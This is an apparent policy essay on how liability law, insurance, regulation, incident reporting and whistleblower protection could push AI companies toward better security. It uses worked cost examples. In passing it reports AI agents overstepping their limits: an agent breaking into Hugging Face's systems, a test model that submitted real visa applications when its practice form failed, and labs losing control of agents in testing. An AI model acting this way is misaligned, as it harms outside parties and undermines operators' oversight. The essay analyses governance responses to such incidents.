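Under negligence, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. Under product liability, the maker pays if a defect in the product caused the harm. In the United States, a victim who blames a product's design usually must show that a safer design was feasible, which makes the rule similar to negligence. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. In many places, this rule applies to people who keep tigers (Kahn 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction*).

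In the earlier example of the email agent, a breach would cost the company $10 million and outsiders $80 million. With no liability, the company would spend $1 million on hardening. Strict liability for all losses would raise that to $5 million, the best amount for the company and outsiders combined.

A negligence rule can have the same effect at less cost to the company. If courts treat spending $5 million on security as reasonable care, a company that spends that much owes outsiders nothing. But courts may not know how much care is reasonable. If they accept an industry custom of $2 million, the company will spend only $2 million.

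| Rule | Company's best spending | Breach probability | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $1 million | 0.20 | $3.0 million |
| Negligence, courts expect $2 million of care | $2 million | 0.13 | $3.3 million |
| Strict liability, company pays 30% of outsiders' losses | $2.7 million | 0.11 | $6.4 million |
| Negligence, courts expect $5 million of care | $5 million | 0.07 | $5.7 million |
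| Strict liability, company pays all of outsiders' losses | $5 million | 0.07 | $11 million |

Strict liability also rewards care that a court would never ask about, such as research into a new defence, and it affects whether the company sells the agent at all. Suppose the agent earns $8 million a year before hardening costs and expected losses, and brings customers no benefit beyond what they pay. Under negligence, the company keeps selling it because it bears only $5.7 million of those costs. Under full strict liability, it bears all $11 million and stops selling, which is better overall because the agent costs more than it earns.

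### How much of the loss comes back

Companies rarely pay for all the harm they cause. The 30% in the table could come about like this:

1. A breach costs outsiders $80 million, but some never learn which company leaked their data. The rest trace $60 million of losses to the company.
2. Contract terms that limit the company's liability rule out $12 million of that, leaving $48 million.
3. Victims fail to prove that the company caused half of the remaining losses, so it pays $24 million.

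The company's own loss from a breach is then $34 million, and it spends about $2.7 million on security. That is still well below $5 million, but the total expected cost to everyone falls from $19 million to $12.4 million, close to the lowest possible total of $11 million. Making the company pay less than a third of outsiders' losses achieves about four-fifths of the possible improvement because the first few million dollars of security spending do the most good.

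A clear standard of care could work better. Even if the company expects to pay only 30% of outsiders' losses, it would choose to meet a $5 million standard, because its expected cost would be $5.7 million, compared with $6.4 million if it ignored the standard. Ignoring the standard would be cheaper only if the share fell below about 22%.

Liability has less effect on firms too small to pay large claims. A company with $15 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so it would spend only about $1.4 million on security, however large the claims. Many firms that build agents on a lab's model are probably small, which gives victims' lawyers a reason to sue the lab instead.

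### Who answers for a breach in the United States

Several companies may share the blame when an AI agent causes harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists the model's maker, the cloud provider, the business that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is hard while norms of reasonable care are still forming. Another law professor, Anat Lior, thinks courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances without examining the software, as when a self-driving car runs a red light.

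If an attacker hijacks an email agent, the victims' best argument may be that someone gave the agent a permission it didn't need. Customers who sue face the limits in their contracts. Outsiders have no contract, but many US states restrict negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses, which are often what a stolen mailbox causes.

When an agent breaks into another company's systems without an attacker's help, the company that ran the agent is the obvious one to sue. Since 1 January 2026, California has barred developers and users of AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

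### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026, alleging that the company broke California's anti-hacking law. The law covers people who "knowingly" access a computer without permission, which could be hard to prove because OpenAI learned of the breach only about a week after it happened. LASST argues that OpenAI's staff either knew or were wilfully blind (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST also calls OpenAI's "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" an unfair business practice, which is a legal version of the economists' complaint about externalities.

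LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access, not damages, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. Hugging Face is not a party to the case, so LASST has to show that it was harmed itself. It says it had to divert staff and money to respond to the hack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major lab has identified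 (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The state seeks a court order, the profits from the alleged misconduct and fines of $2,500 per violation. The fines would total $200,000 if the court counted 80 violations, which would hardly affect OpenAI's budget, but $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users as a violation.

Neither suit seeks compensation for OpenAI's victim, Hugging Face. But a court order to change how OpenAI tests models could still hurt the company by substantially delaying its research.

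Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI, and that case does include a strict liability claim. The suit concerns harm to users, including the suicide of a 16-year-old, rather than security (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). A ruling on the strict liability claim could still affect later security cases.

*RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports that RAND reviewed 249 lawsuits over generative AI and found that 60% concerned intellectual property or training data. Labs therefore currently have more reason to worry about lawsuits from copyright holders than from victims of a hijacked agent.

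### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

A new EU directive on product liability will apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Axios notes that it will make compensation easier to get for harm from defective commercial AI software. The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless.

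Several of its rules bear directly on security:

- Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the cybersecurity requirements that matter for its safety.
- A maker remains responsible if it fails to supply an update needed to keep the product safe.
- A maker's liability does not shrink because a hacker also contributed to the damage.
- Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or its role in the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.
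- Companies cannot use contract terms to escape this liability.

These rules deal with some of the problems that let British banks avoid paying for cash-machine fraud. A customer who claims that a defective AI agent damaged their property, for example, would no longer have to work out alone what happened inside the company's systems. Makers can defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. That would be hard to argue about prompt injection, which vendors themselves describe as unsolved.

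The directive's main weakness is the limited range of losses it covers. Businesses cannot claim, and individuals can claim only for death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. The directive excludes property used only for work, any data used for work, purely financial losses, and breaches of privacy in themselves.

A person may therefore have a claim if a hijacked agent deletes their family photographs, but a company has none if the agent copies its customer list, even if the theft ruins the company. Suppose the directive covers only $4 million of the $80 million that outsiders lose in the email example. Even if victims recovered all $4 million, the company in that example would raise its security spending only from $1 million to about $1.4 million.

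Businesses have to rely on their contracts and on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases but withdrew it in 2025. People whose personal data leaks may be able to claim under EU data protection law if the company broke that law's security rules. The new directive also exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

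### Should advanced AI count as ultrahazardous?

US courts apply strict liability to some activities that remain dangerous however careful people are, such as blasting with dynamite. Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School argues that they should treat advanced AI the same way, because no safeguard can remove all of its risk to digital infrastructure (Porcaro, 2026, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*). Under such a rule, the hosting provider and the user might each be liable for the whole loss. Judges and juries would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field that changes every few months.

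Prompt injection supports the argument because it has no complete fix. The Hugging Face attack, Porcaro's main example, supports it less well. If Thallam and Horatau are right that ordinary precautions would have stopped or limited the attack, negligence law already covers it. Uren (2026), in *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*, likewise treats the labs' recent break-ins as closer to foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented. On that view, lawsuits under existing law could provide much of the incentive to invest in security, as long as governments don't exempt the labs.

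Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally called activities ultrahazardous because they risk injury and property damage, not stolen data or financial loss. State legislatures could extend strict liability to data theft and financial loss. Otherwise, it might apply to an AI attack that shuts down a hospital but not to one that empties a bank account.

Whether AI labs should be exempt from liability is disputed. Uren backs the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who told a House committee in September 2026 that labs should be liable for what they build and objected to their requests for liability shields. In April OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would limit labs' liability even for disasters that kill or seriously injure 100 people or cause $1 billion in property damage (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Backs Bill That Would Limit Liability for AI-Enabled Mass Deaths*). Senators from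 both parties have instead pushed for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

In *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), Bruce Schneier would start by holding companies responsible for the AI agents they use, as they would be for human agents. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had promised a passenger, although the airline claimed that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Without such a rule, Schneier writes, companies could replace staff with AI and escape responsibility for mistakes.

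This rule gives a business good reason to limit an agent's permissions. But the business may be unable to fix the model, and the lab has an incentive to do so only if the business can pass the cost on to it or switch to another lab. Many small customers may fail to get the lab to do work that would benefit them all, as in Tsoy's model of separate bargaining.

### The objections to strict liability

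Kahn reports three objections to strict liability: it might not work, it could hold back open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' markets.

Liability would work poorly where the damage exceeds what a company owns or where nobody can trace it, as when a foreign state secretly uses stolen weights. Strict liability would not help with either problem, though it would spare victims from having to prove that the company was careless.

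The worry about open models, whose weights anyone can download, is more serious. Their developers cannot monitor how people use them or withdraw them after a flaw appears. The developers also receive little of the benefit. Suppose an open model is worth $50 million to its users and $5 million to its developer, and causes $10 million of harm. It benefits society overall, but a developer who had to pay for all the harm wouldn't release it.

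In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi replies that giving something away has never entitled people to cause harm, and that courts have abandoned a similar immunity for charities. That is a good reason not to exempt all open models from liability, especially those whose harm outweighs their benefits. But it doesn't help the useful model in the example, which might need a subsidy or a cap on its developer's liability.

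Strict liability could also lead labs to compete with their customers. If a lab has to pay whenever a travel agency misuses its model, the lab may prefer to sell travel services itself and control how the model behaves. One company would then have the incentive and the power to secure the whole product, but travelers would have fewer firms to choose from. Courts could make labs less likely to enter their customers' markets by holding the travel agency liable for harm caused by the permissions it grants, and the lab liable for harm caused by the model's flaws.

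Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, objects that strict liability can greatly increase the cost of insuring against injury, which could hurt the people liability is meant to protect (Geistfeld, 2026, *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*). Companies are likely to pass much of that cost on to customers, who might have insured themselves for less.

Yet negligence liability can discourage companies from disclosing dangers, a problem that strict liability partly avoids. A company that openly warns about a danger creates evidence that it could have foreseen the harm, so its lawyers have reason to discourage candour, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Behind the Curtain*. Under strict liability, the company has to pay for the harm whether or not it could have foreseen it, so it has less to lose by publishing what it knows. It would still have some reason to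 stay silent, because punitive damages can depend on whether it knew of the danger.

Both sides of the liability debate include parties with a financial interest. OpenAI would gain from limits on liability. Ryan Clarkson, who told Axios that existing law can do much of what is needed, runs a firm that sues AI companies. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* says that some supporters of wider liability are trial lawyers who would like more business.

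### How an insurer could reward security

Insurance can weaken or preserve the effect of liability, depending on what the insurer can observe. Suppose the company with the email agent insures itself against the $24 million it would owe outsiders after a breach.

| | Insurer cannot observe security | Insurer checks security and adjusts the premium |
|---|---|---|
| Company's spending on hardening | $1 million | $2.7 million |
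| Breach probability | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Premium that covers expected claims | $4.8 million | $2.6 million |
| Company's total expected cost | $7.8 million | $6.4 million |

If the premium doesn't depend on how careful the company is, insurance creates moral hazard, which cancels the incentive that liability created. If hardening its systems lowers the premium, the company spends as much on security as it would without insurance. It comes out about $1.4 million ahead, so an inspection that costs less than that would be worthwhile.

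An insurer can also set conditions. It could refuse to cover an agent that reads private email and can send messages to any address, or make the company pay the first few million dollars of each claim. It can learn which precautions work by comparing claims from many companies, whereas a single company has too few breaches to learn this on its own. If governments required small firms to buy insurance, victims could collect even when a firm had few assets. But a large lab might meet such a requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary, so no outsider would inspect its security.

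AI makes this harder in two ways. A vendor may replace its model soon after the inspection, and one flaw can affect many customers at once. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance of losing $5 million in a year. If their risks are independent, the insurer will seldom pay more than $100 million. If they all use the same model and a single flaw would affect all of them, the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $5 billion. The expected loss is $50 million either way, but in the second case the insurer needs far more money in reserve and has to charge higher premiums to cover the expense of holding it.

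### What insurers do now

RAND researchers Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson examined insurers' filings with US regulators. Hinton reports that they found some insurers exclude AI losses, some cover them, and a larger group have policies that don't mention AI.

| Company | Position on AI losses |
|---|---|
| Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy forms | Optional exclusions for injury, property damage and advertising harm from generative AI |
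| Berkley | Exclusion in specialty policies for almost anything connected with AI |
| Munich Re | Covers developers and users for poor performance, bias, privacy violations and other losses |
| AXA XL | Covers firms that build AI applications for poisoned training data and some legal violations |
| Coalition | Covers AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions |
| Armilla and AIUC | Sell separate AI policies |

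More than 80% of US property and casualty policies use ISO's forms, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted the AI exclusions. Insurers' interest in them seems to be growing, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026).

Where a policy doesn't mention AI, the customer may be covered but can expect a dispute. Even insurers that discuss AI risk openly can leave coverage unclear. AXA XL described four kinds of AI loss, including a data breach and an outage at an AI provider, and said they involve different policies, but it didn't say which policy would pay for each (Hinton, 2026, *One AI Failure, Four Policies*).

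CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* accuses insurers of "regulating by withdrawal" because they exclude AI when they could set standards for covering it. Exclusions can make companies more careful, since a company without cover bears its own losses. But that works only if the company knows it has no cover and has enough money to be worth suing. Erin Kenneally, who follows the market closely, thinks many companies have lost cover without noticing (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Her company, DLTASKOP, aims to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risk, so she benefits if insurers think they lack that evidence.

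Kenneally also claims that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. IBM's survey seems to suggest that such controls do matter, since 92% of the organisations that reported attacks on their AI lacked proper access controls. The figures could both be right, because many AI incidents, such as false answers and deepfakes, involve no attack on the victim's systems, and access controls cannot prevent those.

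Estimates of the largest losses also tend to come from interested parties. AIUC, which sells AI policies, estimates that an AI catastrophe would cause around $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Solove, 2026, *Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King*). Companies have legal reasons to tell investors about every serious risk, but the warning is also consistent with the problem of one flaw affecting many customers.

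Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two law professors, think the worries about insurance will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect AI insurance to develop like cyber insurance, which started small and grew into a US market worth $16.6 billion (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026, *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*).

### Did cyber insurance improve security?

The cyber insurance market is large, but in 2021 the British think tank RUSI concluded that cyber insurance had done less for security than policymakers had hoped. For years many insurers relied on short questionnaires to assess customers' security. Competition discouraged tougher checks, because a company that disliked one insurer's questions could go to another.

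Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, caused heavy losses around 2020. Insurers responded by raising premiums, and many began to require multifactor login and secure backups. This shows that insurers can push companies to adopt known precautions once claims become expensive enough. The number of breaches insurers prevented is harder to establish. Some insurers report that their customers make fewer claims than average, but reporting this helps them sell policies, and careful companies may be more likely to choose a demanding insurer.

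AI insurers could start by rewarding precautions that they can check and many companies still lack, such as access controls and narrow permissions for agents. They would have more trouble rewarding a better defence against prompt injection, because they would first need to know that it works. An insurer that paid for the necessary tests would also help its rivals, who could copy the resulting discounts without sharing the cost.

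## Could rules, disclosure duties and purchasing power realign incentives?

Governments and large customers can demand security before a breach happens, instead of leaving victims to seek compensation afterwards. This gives companies a financial reason to secure their systems if someone checks compliance and if failing costs more than complying. Few AI rules met both conditions by December 2026. The EU required adequate security for the most powerful models, while US states mostly asked labs to publish their own security plans and report the worst incidents.

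### What made compliance pay in other industries

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines existing security rules in several US industries for lessons. The RAND team compared eight sets of rules, although the team wrote that there were seven. The rules cover chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, health records, payment cards, cloud services for the government, and contractors that handle classified or sensitive defence information. The team also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025, but few of them worked at an AI lab.

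Mitch and colleagues found four elements in every set of rules. Where one of them was weak, fewer companies complied.

| Element | What happened where it was weak |
|---|---|
| An overseer with authority, staff and expertise | The number of investigators for health-data rules fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while breaches and complaints rose |
| Clear requirements | The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade |
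| Independent verification | Defence contractors vouched for their own security until audits in 2019 found gaps such as missing multifactor login |
| Enforcement | Some electricity companies did not fully follow voluntary standards, and in 2005 Congress allowed the industry's standards body to penalise them |

Payment cards show how an industry can regulate itself. Thieves can use card numbers stolen from one careless shop at many others, so every bank and shop depends on the security of the least careful one. After widespread fraud, the card industry wrote 12 security requirements for everyone who handles card data. Shops have a reason to follow them because card companies can fine a shop's bank, which can pass on the fine or stop processing the shop's payments. For a shop that earns $100,000 a year from card sales and would spend $10,000 on compliance, complying is worthwhile if it lowers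 the chance of losing a year's card business by more than 10 percentage points. But some of the scanning tools used to check compliance missed known flaws, so shops with serious weaknesses could still get certificates.

A nuclear accident would mostly hurt people outside the company that caused it, so the market gives operators too little reason to prevent one. But operators need a licence to run a plant, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke it. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in $960,000 a day, so a month's suspension would cost its operator about $29 million in revenue. Operators must also report events that could compromise security. The commission concentrates its inspections on plants with repeated or serious events and publishes the penalties it imposes.

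Mitch and colleagues could not tell which rules protected best because they had little public data on how secure the regulated companies were. Their evidence mostly concerns whether companies comply, and a company can comply with a poor standard.

### Four options for AI labs

The RAND team then outlined four ways to improve security at frontier labs.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
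|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards for high-risk models | High | High | Heavy |
| Government approval as a condition of federal use | Medium | Medium | Varies with the use |
| Certification by an industry consortium | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

Under the strictest option, Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department. Developers would register their models, and the institute would sort them into risk tiers by the computing power used to train them. It would approve security plans, inspect labs and try to break into their systems, and it could fine a lab or suspend its operations. This is the only option that covers every developer of high-risk models. In the earlier game between two labs, a penalty that applies to both removes the advantage one gains by skimping on security while the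 other pays for it.

Government approval would bind only labs that want federal business, and certification would bind only labs that join the consortium. The comparison with payment cards is weak here because card companies control access to card payments, which most shops need. A consortium of AI labs would control nothing comparable, so a lab that refused certification would mainly risk its reputation.

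Mitch and colleagues think mandatory standards make more sense if AI could cause catastrophic harm to society, and lighter ones if it probably can't. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US specialists to assess 11 kinds of measures. The specialists expressed limited optimism about laws in general.

### What European and state laws require

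| Law | Main security duties | Start date | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must protect them adequately and report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and devices must build in security, supply updates and report flaws that attackers are exploiting | September 2026 for reporting, December 2027 for the rest | 2.5% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
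| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers must publish and follow a plan that covers the security of unreleased weights; frontier developers must report critical safety incidents | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with faster reporting | January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how model developers can comply with the AI Act. Labs that sign it set a goal of protecting against at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. This goal is close to RAND's SL3. They also agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

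The Hugging Face attack became an early test of the AI Act. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises models such as OpenAI's, but the office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. The Act defines a serious incident as one involving death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance also includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

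The Cyber Resilience Act more directly addresses the practice of selling products first and fixing them later. From December 2027, makers may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and they must normally provide security updates for at least five years. Since September 2026, they have had to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. The law covers a browser with a built-in agent, but it often won't cover a chatbot that people use only through a website. It is uncertain how regulators will apply the ban on known vulnerabilities to prompt injection.

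SB 53 lets each lab decide how much security to promise, but the state can fine a lab that breaks its published plan, so a cautious lawyer may advise promising less. The reporting duty is also narrow, because a lab must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. It could keep quiet about a spy who had copied a model but not yet used it. Labs usually have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's law and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315, set the usual deadline at 72 hours from 2027 but define a critical safety incident in essentially the same way. Fischer and Presta found that no rogue-agent incident had clearly met that definition by the end of November 2026.

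The size of the fines matters too. The company with the email agent would be $2.7 million worse off if it spent $5 million on hardening instead of $1 million. If a law required the higher amount, a single $1 million fine would not change the company's choice, even if regulators caught every violation. The EU's fines rise with revenue, so a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $600 million. Even a 1% chance of that fine is an expected cost of $6 million.

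American states have mostly pursued AI companies under older laws. Dempsey reports in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* that fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI in August 2026 to preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident, saying it may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. Alabama and California then issued subpoenas. These laws let states punish a company for misleading the public about its security, but they don't specify how secure it must be.

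### The gap in US federal law

No federal law clearly requires AI companies to report that their agents have broken into someone's systems. The main federal hacking law covers intentional access, which is hard to prove when an agent acted without instructions. Rules that would require critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents were still unfinished in September 2026, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026).

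Congress had many proposals but had passed no general AI security law. Eleven AI bills left committee over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). By December, lawmakers were already discussing what the next Congress would do (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026).

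A federal law could also reduce labs' duties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the proposed FRONTIER Act would override the laws in California, New York and Illinois. One national rule would be cheaper to follow than three state rules, but if a court struck down the new reporting system, the state laws might already have been overridden.

The federal government can also put pressure on a lab by restricting exports of its models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed an export restriction on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 that cut off all access to them, then lifted it 18 days later. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* calls the new approach "an ad hoc licensing regime". It puts a company's revenue at risk, as a nuclear licence does, but a nuclear operator knows what it must do to keep its licence. A lab that doesn't know which precautions would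 satisfy the government has less reason to pay for any particular one.

### The October 2026 instruction to disclose

On 9 October 2026 the White House told AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair the harm. Anthropic had just told the government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications on a State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but that form failed to load, so the model found the real one and submitted it. None of the applications went through.

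The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said disclosure was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) noted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the task force's statement named no penalty or enforcement mechanism. The administration could still create problems for a lab that didn't disclose, but labs can't easily weigh unspecified consequences against the embarrassment they know a report would bring.

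A week later, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents, including preserving evidence and notifying the government. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that the definition excludes actions caused by a prompt injection, because an attacker directed them. The task force's instruction seems broad enough to include those.

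Thallam, who blames the recent testing failures on neglect of old security standards, suggests that Congress set up an incident-reporting system. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), which Thallam helped write, had earlier proposed a voluntary national hub for reports of AI failures, accidents and security breaches. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a similar voluntary programme. A voluntary hub would help companies that want to warn others but don't know whom to tell, though it would do little about companies that benefit from staying silent. A bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran would instead require reports of high-risk incidents, according to PYMNTS.

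### How reporting changes incentives, and how it can backfire

A duty to report gives companies a stronger reason to be careful, because customers, investors and victims learn about failures that a company might have hidden. It also spreads knowledge that no company would pay to produce for its rivals. If five labs each report that an agent escaped through the same kind of software, a sixth can fix its own copy. Reports of near-misses are useful for the same reason, and near-misses are more common than disasters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm, a much wider definition than SB 53's. Insurers could use such reports to learn which precautions reduce claims.

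Disclosure deadlines don't help when a company has not found the problem. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, so a rule requiring disclosure within 15 days of discovery would have changed little. OpenAI took about two months to find the Australian Medicare breach, and the same rule would have shortened its delay by less than two weeks.

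Worse, a reporting duty can discourage a company from looking for incidents. Suppose a lab's agents cause ten minor incidents a year, and each one that becomes public costs the lab $2 million in lost business and legal fees. Better monitoring would find all ten and stop them sooner, saving the lab $5 million a year after the cost of the monitoring. Without it, outsiders would find three.

| | Lab monitors | Lab does not monitor |
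|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | $6 million from the three public incidents, less $5 million saved = $1 million | $6 million |
| Duty to report whatever it finds | $20 million from ten reports, less $5 million saved = $15 million | $6 million |
| Duty to report, at half the cost for incidents the lab reports itself | $10 million less $5 million saved = $5 million | $6 million |

With no duty to report, the lab monitors its agents but doesn't disclose what it finds. A simple duty to report gives it a reason not to monitor, since that saves it $9 million. Regulators could correct this by fining the lab more than $3 million for each incident that outsiders find first, or by requiring it to monitor. They could also make self-reporting cheaper, as in the last row.

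According to Hoefer, a candid report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor needs. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer warns that disclosure mandates can invite lawsuits and produce information of little use, and suggests limiting them to critical incidents. Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit, replies that a well-designed system reduces the risk of litigation, because a company can use its reports to show in court that it acted reasonably.

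The task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software vendor's website. This limit is safer if it covers only regulators' fines, and only for companies that report promptly and honestly. If it also stopped victims from claiming compensation, a lab that harmed people could owe them nothing as long as it reported the incident.

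Companies that suffer AI-powered attacks may also hesitate to report them. On 12 November, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report such attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). A 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, but it was close to expiring at the time.

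### Evidence from breach-notification laws

Laws that require companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen offer the best evidence on whether disclosure reduces harm. US states adopted these laws at different times, so Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti could compare identity-theft reports from 2002 to 2009 in states with and without them. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

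That is a modest benefit, and better security at companies may not explain all of it. Some companies may have improved their security to avoid sending customers an embarrassing letter, but customers who got a letter could also cancel a card before a thief used it. AI companies' customers can sometimes protect themselves in the same way, for instance by changing a password that a hijacked agent leaked. Nobody can revoke stolen model weights, so a duty to disclose such a theft would have to work mainly by making labs more careful beforehand.

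Publicising breaches was not enough to secure US health records. The health department lists breaches that affect more than 500 people on a website known as the "wall of shame", but its audits in 2016 and 2017 found widespread failures to follow the security rules. At one point the department had only 60 investigators to enforce those rules across more than a million organisations. There are far fewer frontier labs, so a small expert team could inspect them all.

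### Protecting employees who report

A lab's employees see it every day, far more often than an inspector does. In an earlier example, an employee thought that raising a security concern carried a 10% chance of losing a job worth $2 million, an expected cost of $200,000. If a law let dismissed employees recover three-quarters of their loss, the expected cost would fall to $50,000.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave little protection because they mainly cover reports of illegal conduct, and poor security at an AI lab may be legal.

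SB 53 protects lab employees who report a serious danger from catastrophic risks, even if no law has been broken, but only if their job includes assessing or managing such risks. An engineer on another team who noticed unprotected model weights might have to rely on older law. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would protect workers throughout the industry and stop employers from making them sign away those protections. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident in confidence, but it doesn't include such protections, so an employee who used its channel could still lose their job.

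Legal protection is also limited because it is very hard to prove that a dismissal was retaliation, as Sayidali and colleagues point out. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 are still disputing the reason for their dismissal.

### What large buyers can demand

A large customer can demand terms that a small one can't, because the vendor has more to lose by refusing. Without any new law, the customer can refuse to sign until the vendor shares attack rates, lets independent testers try the agent, promises to report breaches within a set number of hours and accepts liability for more than one year's fees.

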